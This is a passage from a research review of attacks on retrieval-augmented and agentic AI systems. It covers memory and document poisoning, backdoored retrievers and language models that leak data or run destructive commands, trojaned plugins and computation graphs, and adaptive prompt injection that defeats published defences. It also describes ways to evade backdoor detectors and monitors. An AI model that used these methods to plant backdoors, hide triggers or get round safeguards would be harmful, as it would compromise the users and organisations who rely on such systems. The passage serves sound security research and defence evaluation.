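Telling the assistant not to save memories from outside documents protected some models better than others. With one carefully tuned set of instructions, Kimi K2.6 saved false memories about what to say in 6.2% of tests, down from 95% with no defence. When the attacker rewrote the attack text with access to the defended prompt, the rate rose to 64.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro saved none in either test.

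An attacker may not need to give the assistant any instruction about memory. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four ways in which an agent's memory gets written:

- An outside text tells the agent to save something.
- The agent's standing instructions tell it to save whatever seems useful.
- The agent summarises a long session to free up space.
- The agent turns a completed task into a procedure that it can reuse.

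A false statement that Harlow Freight has changed banks could get in by the second route simply because it looks like a useful business fact. Repeating it in several documents could help it survive the summary in the third route, since agents tend to treat repetition as a sign of importance. The fourth route may do the most damage, because the agent follows a saved procedure step by step and may build later versions of it on a false step.

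Dash and colleagues tested six classes of attack on two agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, and found an average success rate of about 50%. They counted an attack as successful if the malicious content got into memory, so this figure isn't comparable with Pulipaka and colleagues' overall rates. Agents that wrote and retrieved memories more readily were easier to attack.

### Comparing the attackers' budgets

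The success rates above come from attackers with different means:

| Study | Documents planted | Text written or edited | Knowledge of the question | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 5 per question | The question and a short passage | Exact wording | Over 90% |
| Yang and colleagues, black-box | 5 per question | The question and a short passage | Exact wording | 63% on Natural Questions, with a reranker |
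| Yang and colleagues, reranker known | 1 per question | The same, with a few characters changed | Exact wording | 59% on Natural Questions, with a reranker |
| Zhurekbay and colleagues | 1 per question | The question and up to 100 words | Exact wording and correct answer | 31–94% |
| Lu and colleagues | 1 per question | About 220 words | Exact wording | 61–91%, in small stores |
| Chen and colleagues, one fact | 1 | A full document based on a genuine one | The fact, but not the wording | 59–96% |
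| Chen and colleagues, many facts | 1 | A full document based on a genuine one | The source document only | 16–19% |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | 1 | A passage added to a document the user opens | The general subject | 3–74% on related requests |

None of these attackers needs to query the victim's system, but most of them test their text on other models first. Chen and colleagues' attacker may score 120 drafts on substitute models. Yang and colleagues' white-box attacker tries a change at every possible position in the text, which takes hundreds of runs of the reranker. The DenialRAG attacker normally makes two calls to a language model. A firm that limits or monitors queries to its assistant would not notice this preparation.

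Planting more documents helps the attacker more in some stores than in others. When the attacker knew the reranker, the success rate of Yang and colleagues' attack rose from 59% with one planted document to 72% with five on Natural Questions, and from 32% to 53% on MS MARCO. At five documents per question, an attacker who wants to falsify answers to 100 different questions would need 500 documents, which may be harder to plant unnoticed.

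The frozen attacker in the BadSKP study had much more knowledge and access than the attackers in the table, so its success rates don't show what an outsider with one document could achieve. Chen and colleagues' attacker is closer to that outsider, but still has to choose a fact that someone will ask about and get the document into the store.

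## What does control of a component add?

An attacker who controls a component can do some kinds of damage without planting documents, and can make planted documents succeed where they would otherwise fail. In the BadSKP study, control of the soft-prompt module added little to the rate of forced refusals, but control of other components has produced much larger gains in other experiments.

### Malicious retrievers without planted documents

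*Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) studied an attacker who publishes an altered retriever but can't add, edit or delete anything in the victim's document store. The victim runs an agentic search system, in which a language model searches several times and reads each set of results before deciding what to do next. The retriever receives the user's original question along with each new query, so a trigger word in the question is present in every search.

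As in BadSKP's trojaned setting, the attacker trains the component to work normally on clean questions and misbehave when the trigger is present. In the simplest version, the attacker wants low-relevance passages to rank above the useful ones. Xu and colleagues trained a separate retriever for each of three triggers: the words "author" and "how", and the symbol "##". Each retriever's training set had 27,500 clean examples and about 2,750 poisoned ones.

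F1 measures answer quality by scoring the overlap between the system's answer and the correct one from 0 to 100. Across two retrievers and two sets of 1,000 questions, the backdoor changed F1 on ordinary questions by at most 1.92 points in either direction. Adding the trigger cut F1 by 18.8 to 30.9 points.

If the trigger is an ordinary word, the attacker can wait for users to type it. On 90 unmodified questions that happened to contain "author", F1 was 13.9 to 34.7 points lower with the backdoored retrievers than with the original ones. Average accuracy can hide this effect even when the trigger is fairly common. In one sample of 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, only eight contained the trigger. A 15-point loss on those eight would lower the average by about 0.1 points, so a firm would have to compare results separately for the questions containing each word to notice it.

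In a second attack, the retriever favours one document already in the store. Xu and colleagues chose an article about Pavia Cathedral. For at least 99.8% of questions containing the trigger, this article was among the top three results of every search, even though the agent kept changing its queries. It appeared for fewer than 3% of questions without the trigger.

A third attack wastes the victim's money by returning passages that tend to keep the agent searching. At the strongest setting, the number of searches per question rose by 78% to 88% and the time to answer by 80% to 126%. The answers also got worse, with F1 falling by 24 to 29 points.

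None of these attacks produces a false answer of the attacker's choice, so the Harlow fraudster would still need to plant an invoice. Xu and colleagues' attacker also uses knowledge of the victim's documents to train the retriever. That knowledge is easy to get if the store holds public scientific papers, but much harder if it holds a firm's invoices.

### Malicious retrievers with planted documents

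Attackers who plant false documents succeed less often when the system prompt tells the language model to check what it reads. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) found in *DisarmRAG* that common prompts of this kind cut the average success rate of earlier poisoning attacks from 82.3% to 22.3%.

The attacker could plant another document that tells the model to trust its sources, but a normal retriever ranks it low because that instruction has nothing to do with the user's question. Dai and colleagues tried three existing methods of rewording such a document to make it rank higher. Two got it retrieved for at most 34% of questions. The third always worked, but the text had a perplexity of about 2,800, compared with 35 for normal text, so a filter or the model itself could easily flag it as suspicious.

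An attacker who controls the retriever doesn't need to reword the instruction. DisarmRAG edits the retriever's weights so that it returns the instruction for one chosen question, which serves as the trigger, and nearly the same results as before for other questions. The attacker also plants documents that state the false answer.

On Natural Questions, DisarmRAG succeeded 80% to 95% of the time across six language models, while attacks that only planted documents never succeeded more than 48% of the time. With GPT-4o mini, DisarmRAG outperformed the best of those attacks by 46 percentage points. Because all the attackers could plant documents, this comparison measures what control of a retriever adds more directly than the BadSKP results do. Dai and colleagues had developed their instruction against similar defensive prompts, which could have exaggerated the difference. However, the attack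 still succeeded at least 85% of the time against defensive wording they had not used in development.

They also compared DisarmRAG with TrojanRAG, an earlier attack that trains the retriever to return planted text when a query contains a fixed trigger. Their version of TrojanRAG succeeded at most 65% of the time, compared with 94% for DisarmRAG. It did best when the trigger retrieved only the instruction. When they trained it to retrieve both the instruction and the false documents, it never retrieved the instruction, and the success rate fell to about 42%.

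TrojanRAG's trigger is meant to work in many different questions, an advantage that this comparison doesn't measure. The DisarmRAG attacker has to choose the questions before publishing the retriever. Editing one retriever for 25 questions at once lowered DisarmRAG's success rate on Natural Questions to 78%. It also did more damage to ordinary searches, lowering some measures of retrieval quality by three to five points.

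TrustRAG, a defence that groups the retrieved documents and removes suspicious ones, initially held DisarmRAG to a 21.8% success rate. After Dai and colleagues adapted the instruction, the rate rose to 71.7%. A firm that tested the defence only against the original instruction would have thought it much safer than it was.

Programming assistants also use retrievers to find example code. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, trained one to favour code containing a certain identifier whenever a request contained an ordinary word such as "file". They planted vulnerable code amounting to less than 0.05% of the store. The retriever put some of it in the top five results for 51% of the targeted requests, and GPT-4o wrote vulnerable code in more than 40% of cases. An earlier backdoor for code retrievers got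 planted code into the top five only about 1% of the time, so controlling the retriever does not guarantee success.

### Language models that leak documents or run commands

*RAGLeak* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who publishes a language model and later queries a victim's system that uses it. The attacker doesn't know which retriever or documents the victim has. When a query contains a trigger emoji, the model outputs the retrieved documents in a disguised form, and the attacker decodes them with a second model. The attacker doesn't need direct access to the document store, because the victim's retriever fetches the documents and passes them to the malicious model.

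The experiments covered medical conversations, company emails and computer code, with three models of about 3 billion parameters. An attempt counted as successful if the recovered text overlapped sufficiently with the retrieved documents:

| | Medical conversations | Company emails | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, ordinary query | 0–1% | 0% | 40–44% |
| Clean model, query that asks for the documents | 3–10% | 32–58% | 52–67% |
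| RAGLeak | 91–100% | 58–73% | 86–88% |

The code results are hard to interpret, because a clean model's normal answers often resembled the retrieved code closely enough to count as leaks. For emails, asking a clean model for the documents worked up to 58% of the time, and the backdoor added only 7 to 26 percentage points. The gain was far larger for medical conversations, where the clean models rarely complied.

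The backdoor was better at avoiding filters. A filter that blocks answers resembling the retrieved documents stopped every leak by the other methods but almost none of RAGLeak's. Across all three defences in the study, RAGLeak's success rate never fell by more than 10 points. However, none of those defences was designed to detect disguised text. The backdoor's output doesn't read like normal language, so a filter that blocks unreadable answers might catch it. The attacker also needs to query the system, which would require a staff login for the Harlow assistant.

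When software acts on a model's output, a backdoor can cause harm beyond a wrong answer. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models of 4 and 9 billion parameters for use as coding agents, which read files and run commands on the user's computer. The trigger was a keyword in text returned by a tool, such as the contents of a project file. After reading it, the model issued a command that deleted the user's files, leaked data or let the attacker connect to the machine. The attacker still has to get the keyword into text the agent reads, but the keyword contains no instruction, so a filter for hidden instructions would have little to detect.

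The attack needed many poisoned training examples to work on unfamiliar projects. It never succeeded there when there were at most 10% as many poisoned examples as clean ones. At 25% it succeeded 33% to 63% of the time, and at 50%, 84% to 95% of the time. As with the SilentCall backdoor, a publisher could realistically reach such proportions, but an outside contributor probably could not.

Syros and colleagues also made a version that responded to the keyword only if the surrounding software offered the model one particular tool. With the tool, the smaller model carried out the attack 63% of the time and the larger one 95%. Without the tool, or in different software, the rate was zero. A firm that tested the model in a simplified environment could therefore miss the backdoor even if its tests included the keyword.

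A monitor that reads the models' reasoning could catch this attack, because the models wrote there that they had noticed the trigger. Syros and colleagues found that these remarks were necessary. When they left them out of the training examples, the success rate on unfamiliar projects fell to 1% or less. However, they cite other work in which a poisoned model's reasoning looked entirely harmless.

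### Plugins, chat templates and computation graphs

An attacker can also hide a backdoor in a steering plugin, which is much smaller than a model. The plugin changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights, by adding a vector to its internal state while it runs, for example to make it refuse more harmful requests. *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined eight libraries and frameworks for such plugins. None checked a digital signature or a hash, and all eight let a plugin read and change the model's state at any layer. In four of them, loading a plugin could also run arbitrary code.

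They then built a plugin that increases refusals, as advertised, but promotes a chosen brand when a user asks a shopping question. A small controller reads the model's internal state and selects which of two vectors to add. The subject of the question triggers the promotion, so the attacker needs no secret trigger word.

Yan and colleagues tested six brands on five models. The models mentioned the chosen brand in 62% to 100% of answers to shopping questions with the plugin and in 4% to 60% without it, so the rates with the plugin overstate its effect. Mentions of Mercedes rose from 9% to 96% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while mentions of Nike rose from 60% to 84% on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

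The plugin also did its advertised job well. The five models refused between 16% and 96% of harmful requests without it, and at least 96% with it. A firm that tested only refusals would have good reason to adopt the plugin. The firm could find the promotion if it thought to ask shopping questions with the plugin on and off.

Some model files store the weights together with a computation graph, which lists the calculations the model performs. *ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025) adds steps to this graph that look for a trigger phrase and, if they find it, shift the model's internal state away from refusing. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from zero to 62% for a Phi-3 model and 70% for a Llama 3.2 model, while response times increased by only 1.2%.

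A firm that compared only the weights with the developer's originals would find no difference. Schulz and colleagues recommend hashing the whole graph as well. That works if the developer publishes a hash for the same format, but if someone else converted the model, there may be no official version to compare it with.

An attacker could do something similar with a chat template, a short script supplied with a model that combines the system prompt, earlier messages and the new question into the text the model reads. Templates can contain conditions, so an altered one could add an instruction only when a question mentions Harlow Freight. It could place that instruction among the developer's own, where text from a planted invoice would not normally appear. The attack would still depend on the model following the instruction, whereas ShadowLogic changes the calculation directly. It would also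 be easier to find, because an engineer could read the script.

### Does further training remove a backdoor?

Firms often fine-tune a downloaded model on their own data, but there is little reason to expect this to remove a backdoor. Fine-tuning reduces the model's errors on the training examples. If none of them contains the trigger, the model's behaviour after the trigger does not affect the loss, so training does not directly correct it.

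Fine-tuning can still weaken a backdoor by accident, because it changes weights that the backdoor also uses. That happened to the ordinary backdoor in the 2025 study by Cui and colleagues, though not to the version with a trigger chosen to survive. Later tests on other components mostly found small changes:

| Backdoor | Further training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, trigger "author" | Clean fine-tuning | F1 of 25.6 with trigger | 25.5 |
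| Xu and colleagues, trigger "author" | Removing 30% of the weights, then clean fine-tuning | F1 of 25.6 with trigger | 25.5 |
| Chen and colleagues (RAGLeak), medical | Clean fine-tuning | ASR of 91–100% | 89–100% |
| Chen and colleagues (RAGLeak), emails and code | Clean fine-tuning | ASR of 58–88% | 54–86% |
| Syros and colleagues, smaller model | Reinforcement learning on coding tasks | ASR of 94.8% | 96.2% |
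| Syros and colleagues, larger model | Reinforcement learning on coding tasks | ASR of 84.1% | 83.8% |

The F1 figures are for HotpotQA, where the original retriever scored 55.5. Successful removal would have brought the backdoored retriever's score back to about that level.

In the last two rows, the attacker does the extra training. Planting the backdoor made the models worse at programming, so Syros and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, to repair the damage before release. This worked well for the smaller model. Its score on one test of terminal tasks fell from 31.0% to 24.1% and then rose to 35.6%. The larger model recovered less. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, fell from 54.3% to 47.4% and stayed there. A victim who compared the model with the original could notice that loss.

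These results don't show that backdoors are permanent. The German-language backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted faded slowly under continued training on clean text. RAGLeak also lost accuracy in one case, Qwen on code, where the overlap between the recovered text and the original fell from 0.87 to 0.60. Nobody has tested whether ShadowLogic survives fine-tuning, though Schulz and colleagues cite evidence that similar changes to an image-recognition network survived it.

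Xu and colleagues also tried a method designed to remove backdoors. The defender plants a second backdoor and then trains the model to forget it, hoping that this also removes the unknown one. The defender's backdoor went from working every time to never working, but the attacker's remained. The method was designed for image classifiers, and a version made for retrievers might do better.

### Can a defender find the backdoor?

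The attacker can use a milder form of that removal method to hide a backdoor. Xu and colleagues planted a decoy in a retriever that was already backdoored, then briefly trained it to forget the decoy. This altered the signs that detectors look for but left the original backdoor working.

Each of seven detectors received a score from 0 (no better than guessing) to 50 (perfect) for how well it separated inputs with the trigger from inputs without it. For the untargeted attack, the best detector's score fell from 46.5 to 29.3, and another's fell from 44.6 to 14.7. The method made the backdoor harder to detect, but most of the detectors were still clearly better than chance. It was less effective for the backdoor that always returned the same document.

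Those detectors have to run the suspect component. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for the trigger in the weights of a fine-tuned language model without running it. The auditor needs the base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it.

Khilar's method first subtracts the original weights from the suspect's:

ΔW = W − W_ref

It then computes a score sₜ for each token t in the vocabulary, which measures how strongly ΔW acts on that token in the early layers. The raw scores are almost useless, because all fine-tuning of the same original tends to affect similar tokens. Two unrelated clean versions ranked the tokens in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each score with the scores from the clean versions:

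zₜ = (sₜ − μₜ) / σₜ

where μₜ and σₜ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score across those versions. The token with the highest z is the candidate. For a model with the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens.

The method found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar planted in two small models. It also did well against some attackers who tried to evade it. When the attacker left the early layers unchanged, leaving nothing there to read, the method switched to later layers and succeeded in 12 of 14 cases.

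Two adaptive attackers defeated the method. One left more layers unchanged than the method was designed to scan, then added misleading changes to those layers, which reduced the method's success to 0 of 16. When the added changes were random noise of a suitable size, the backdoor still worked in all eight models. Khilar also reports that this kind of evasion destroyed the backdoor in four of eight models, presumably those where the added changes were of a different kind.

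The other attacker added the detector's own score, with a weight λ, to the training loss:

L = L_poison + λ z_trigger

Training then kept the trigger's score low while teaching the model the backdoor. The method failed on all eight models trained this way, while the backdoor always worked and accuracy on clean questions didn't change. The weights still contained information about the trigger. In every model, the trigger ranked first in at least one of the places the method scanned, but a different token had the highest score overall.

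Finding the trigger also doesn't remove the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. Khilar tested only models with fewer than a billion parameters on an artificial task. The method is least reliable when the trigger is a common word, such as "author" in Xu and colleagues' retriever.

Other detectors only classify a component as clean or poisoned. Khilar cites work on adapters in which such a classifier was perfect for 1.5-billion-parameter models but little better than chance for 7-billion-parameter models. Some classifiers need hundreds of labelled examples for each base model, which few firms would have.

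There are also mathematical limits. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can plant backdoors in certain networks that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the weights. In outline, if θ⁰ is an honestly built network and θ′ a backdoored one, every efficient test T satisfies

| Pr[T(θ⁰) = 1] − Pr[T(θ′) = 1] | ≈ 0

so the test gives a warning almost equally often for both. Recovering the trigger is impossible too, because an auditor who had it could confirm the backdoor by trying it.

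The proof covers two kinds of two-layer network in which the developer draws the first-layer weights at random and trains only the second layer. The attacker draws those first-layer weights from a slightly different distribution. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving continuous learning with errors for one kind of network and sparse principal component analysis for the other. Cryptographers and statisticians believe no efficient algorithm can solve these problems. If one were found for either problem, the corresponding guarantee would fail.

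The result doesn't apply directly to the attacks described above, because it assumes an attacker who constructs the weights mathematically, and most of these attackers trained a component on poisoned examples. Khilar describes later proofs for image models and some deeper networks, one of which holds even against an auditor with unlimited computing power, but none covers a language model.

Khilar also cites Kaneko's argument that attackers who rely on training can use only triggers that a model can learn from examples, and that an auditor with the weights can reconstruct any such trigger. Khilar's second adaptive attacker shows why this is difficult in practice. The trigger was still visible in part of the weights, but an auditor who didn't already know the trigger had no reliable way to tell which part that was.

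## What does a white-box worst-case result establish?

A successful white-box attack shows that someone with full knowledge of a system can exploit a weakness in it, but not that an attacker who knows less could do the same. A failed white-box attack is only weak evidence of safety, because a better attack might have worked.

### Comparing what attackers can do

Let C be the set of attacks that a particular attacker is able to carry out, given what the attacker can change and what the attacker knows. V(C) is the success rate of the best attack in that set:

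V(C) = max over a ∈ C of ASR(a)

Suppose a supplier's bookkeeper and a fraudster can both send invoices to the Harlow firm, but only the fraudster has copies of the firm's models. The fraudster can do everything the bookkeeper can, so if C₁ is the bookkeeper's set of attacks and C₂ is the fraudster's, then C₁ ⊆ C₂ and V(C₁) ≤ V(C₂). An "attack" here has to mean a method of producing an invoice, not the finished text, because the bookkeeper could in principle type the fraudster's best invoice by luck. The comparison also assumes that both attack the same system and want the same result.

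Nobody can try every attack in C, so V(C) itself is usually unknown. Researchers try a few attacks, and each ASR they measure is a lower bound on V(C), give or take sampling error. Four things follow:

- If V(C₂) is low, V(C₁) is low as well. A defence that stops everything the fraudster could do also stops the bookkeeper.
- If V(C₂) is high, V(C₁) could still be anything from zero up to V(C₂). The fraudster's success may depend on knowledge that the bookkeeper lacks.
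- If the bookkeeper has an attack that works, V(C₂) is at least as high as that attack's success rate, because the fraudster could use the same method.
- If one of the fraudster's attacks fails, V(C₂) may still be high, because another attack may work.

The last point can matter a great deal. In the BadSKP study by Lyu and colleagues, for example, two text-only attacks never made G-Retriever refuse questions about Joe Biden, while BadSKP made it refuse 97% of the time. All three attacks had the same budget, so the results are three lower bounds on the same V(C). A researcher who had tried only the two text-only attacks could easily have concluded that the system was safe.

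The first point is hard to use because it requires an upper bound on V(C₂), and no number of failed attacks can provide one. A mathematical proof can, but Carlini and colleagues note that, for image classifiers, such proofs generally cover only a specific set of tested examples and guarantee nothing about new inputs.

Even the lower bound can be too low if researchers report each attack's average separately. An attacker who knows the question in advance can choose the best attack for that question, and

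mean over q of [ max over a of s(a, q) ] ≥ max over a of [ mean over q of s(a, q) ]

where s(a, q) is 1 if attack a works on question q and 0 otherwise. If two attacks each work on half of the questions, but on different halves, each has an ASR of 50%. An attacker who picks the right one each time succeeds on every question. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend counting, for each example, whether any of the attacks succeeded.

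### One success rate in two deployments

The risk to an organisation depends on how likely an attempt is as well as on the ASR.

Suppose the best white-box attack on a certain pipeline works 90% of the time, and two organisations use that pipeline. One runs a public help service that reads from an openly editable wiki and names all its models on its website. The other is the Harlow firm, which accepts documents only from known suppliers and doesn't publish its configuration. If each faces at most one attack a year, the yearly risk is:

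risk = p_w s_w + p_b s_b

Here p_w is the chance of an attack by someone who can write to the document store and has full knowledge, and p_b is the chance of an attack by someone who can write to the store but has only black-box knowledge. Their success rates are s_w and s_b. Every probability in this table is invented:

| | Public help service | Harlow firm |
|---|---|---|
| White-box attack in a given year (p_w) | 30% | 0.1% |
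| Black-box attack in a given year (p_b) | 20% | 2% |
| Risk if black-box attacks never work | 27% | 0.09% |
| Risk if they work 5% of the time | 28% | 0.19% |
| Risk if they work 90% of the time | 45% | 1.89% |

In the middle case, the help service's risk is almost 150 times the firm's, although the white-box ASR is the same for both.

The white-box result is also more informative for the help service than for the firm. The help service's risk is at least 27% whatever a black-box attacker can do, so it already has good reason to change something. The firm's risk could be 0.09% or about twenty times that, depending on a success rate that nobody has measured, so it would learn more from a black-box test than from a more precise white-box one. The firm should also consider the size of the loss, since a 0.19% chance of sending a very large payment to a criminal may still justify a telephone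 call.

### Why attack papers and defence papers need different attackers

A paper that proposes an attack claims a lower bound on V(C). By the third point above, that bound also applies to every attacker with more knowledge or access, so it covers more attackers when C is small. An attack that needs one document and no knowledge of the victim's models should worry almost anyone who runs a pipeline, which is more people than should worry about an attack that needs the weights of every component.

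A paper that proposes a defence claims an upper bound on V(C). That claim also applies to attackers with fewer capabilities than C, so it covers more attackers when C is larger. If a filter stops only attackers who don't know it exists, it protects the firm only while it stays secret.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack is enough to show that a defence can be bypassed, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Researchers who test their own defence also have an incentive to stop early, since a failed attack is good news for them. Carlini and colleagues advise them to switch sides once the defence is finished and try as hard as they can to break it. They add that failed attacks are very often the result of a correctable mistake in applying them.

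In 2017 Carlini and Wagner tested defences against an attacker unaware of them, but only to show that some failed even then. They later regretted not making this clear, and asked other researchers to stop citing their paper to justify such tests.

A white-box attack paper is still useful because it can refute a general claim, such as that a soft prompt protects a pipeline from a poisoned graph. A developer might have concluded this after seeing hidden instructions fail against soft prompts. Lyu and colleagues asked whether an attacker who could optimise against the soft prompt could exploit it at all, and a successful attack on one system is enough to show that such an attacker can. The developer then knows which part to fix, even if nobody yet knows how many attackers could do the same.

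White-box attacks can also find rare failures that random testing would miss, because the attacker searches for the inputs that cause them. If a strong attacker searches hard and finds nothing, that is also some evidence that the system won't fail by accident.

### Image classifiers in 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences against adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong label. A white-box attacker normally finds these alterations by following the classifier's gradients. The defences came from papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference, and all nine papers claimed white-box robustness without formal proof.

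Seven of the nine defences relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. They made the gradients missing, random, or too large or small to use, so standard attacks couldn't find the harmful images, which still existed.

Some of these defences, for example, cleaned up each image with a function g before passing it to the classifier f, and g had no usable gradient. But g was meant to leave an image looking almost the same, so g(x) ≈ x. Athalye and colleagues therefore ran the real g when computing the classifier's answer, but treated its derivative as 1 when computing the gradient:

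∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

The result is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps. When a defence altered images at random, the attackers averaged the gradient over many random alterations.

With these methods they broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially. They kept to the limits that each paper had set on the attacker, so the attacker was no stronger than the one each defence was meant to resist. Under attack, the accuracy of the six fell to between 0% and 9%, not counting any extra protection that some of the papers had combined with the new idea. The seventh kept 55%.

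The adversarial training method of Madry and colleagues was one defence whose claims held up. At each training step, they ran a strong attack against the current version of the model and trained it to classify the altered images correctly. On a standard set of small photographs, the model still classified 47% correctly under Athalye and colleagues' attacks, and Madry and colleagues had not claimed more than that.

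### Twelve language-model defences in 2025

Seven years later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found the same problem in defences for language models (*The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025). They tested 12 defences against jailbreaks, in which users try to get prohibited material from a model, or prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in data the model reads. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

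The original evaluations mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, or general-purpose attack programs with small budgets. Nasr and colleagues used four methods, each of which repeatedly proposes an attack text, scores the result and revises the text:

- A gradient method changes the text one token at a time. They found this kind of attack unreliable on language models and used it on only one defence.
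- A reinforcement-learning method trains an attacking model by rewarding it for texts that come closer to succeeding.
- A search method has a language model rewrite the most promising texts, using the victim's replies and scores from a second model. It could query the victim up to 800 times per scenario.
- People write the attacks themselves.

Defences that trained the model on known attacks did badly. Attacks on one of them, MetaSecAlign, had a reported success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and messaging tasks for AI agents, but the search method reached 96%. Another, StruQ, failed in every case that Nasr and colleagues tried.

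Spotlighting separates trusted text from untrusted text with special delimiters and tells the model which to follow. The attack success rate was as low as 1% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the search method raised it to over 95%. An attack can work even if the attacker doesn't know the delimiters, because the model may still follow instructions inside the untrusted section.

The results for two of the models show why a fixed list of attacks can be so misleading:

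| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Repeating the user's request | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI detector | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard detector | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor detector | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
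| PIGuard detector | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a developer who used it to test a useless defence on that model could have reported a perfect score.

The table also contains some good news for defenders. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the search method's success rate from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences like Spotlighting offer no improvement over an undefended model, which fits the Gemini results but not this one. They expect that a larger budget would have raised the 47%, but they didn't test this. PIGuard also resisted attacks better than most defences, but with Gemini 2.5 Pro it reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

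Tests of the MELON defence directly measure how much an attacker can gain from knowing how a defence works. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different, hidden request and flags a possible attack if the agent makes the same tool calls. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the search method succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defence and 95% of the time with full details. In this case, the weaker attacker's success rate was already high enough to reject the defence.

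### People against automated attacks

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public competition with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. They beat every challenge. Because these attackers knew so little about the defences, their success also counts against any claim that the defences would stop a better-informed attacker.

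In each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search method attempted, at least one person succeeded, while the search method succeeded in 69%. That comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search method had one run. Three contestants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two scored lower than the search method.

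These percentages count a scenario as broken if any one of many attempts worked, so they don't measure the chance that a single planted document works. In the competition's Spotlighting challenge, 43.7% of all submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash, but less than 1% did against GPT-5 Mini. A fraudster who can send only one invoice and never sees the assistant's reply can't refine it over hundreds of attempts, unless they can practice on a copy of the system.

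Nasr and colleagues put no limit on the attacker's computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence works at all, not how much computation it takes to break. They accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it would take more computation than anyone has, as with modern ciphers. But they don't consider a defence secure in this sense if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can beat it in a day.

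That rule is sensible for judging defences in general, though a firm might reasonably value a defence that takes a petty fraudster a day of computing to break. In practice, the search method seldom needed an unusually large number of queries. Among the scenarios it broke, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence.

### Stronger attackers in 2026

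By late 2026, newer models resisted many of these attacks. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report that less than 1% of attacks taken from a large public competition succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then built a stronger attacker, in which 16 AI agents work in pairs, share notes and try to improve on one another's best texts.

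They tested it on 100 scenarios where the injected text asks an agent to make a harmless but irrelevant tool call, such as recording someone's blood pressure during a request to book a tutor. They kept the target model the same and changed the model that ran the attacking agents. This table gives the share of scenarios in which the target resisted every attempt within 150 queries:

| Target | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon |
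|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 13% | 11% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 77% | 73% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% |

The strongest of the four attackers broke Gemini 4 Argon in 13% of scenarios within 150 queries and in 34% with the full budget of 320. The other three failed in every scenario, so testing with them alone would have made the model look immune. All four had the same access and the same number of queries, so the difference came only from how well they used them. Letting the attacker read the target's reasoning also helped, lowering Gemini 4 Argon's resistance to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 100% to 92%.

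Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless requests to separate a model's ability to ignore injected instructions from its ability to recognise something dangerous. A model that records an irrelevant blood pressure might still refuse to send money to a stranger, so these rates may overstate the risk of fraud. But they point out that an attacker might build a harmful action from several harmless steps.

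They also switched off the safety classifiers and other protections that Google normally runs outside the model. In a separate test with those protections on, a version of their attacker broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, compared with 2 of 80 for an openly available attack. But that version had only 25 queries per scenario and ran on a different, weaker model, so their best attacker could succeed far more often.

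### Defences that have held so far

Some of the most promising defences restrict what the model can do rather than relying on it to recognise an attack. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules before it runs. With a 7-billion-parameter model as the agent, Progent cut the average attack success rate on three groups of AgentDojo tasks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to get around Progent had a success rate of 2.6%.

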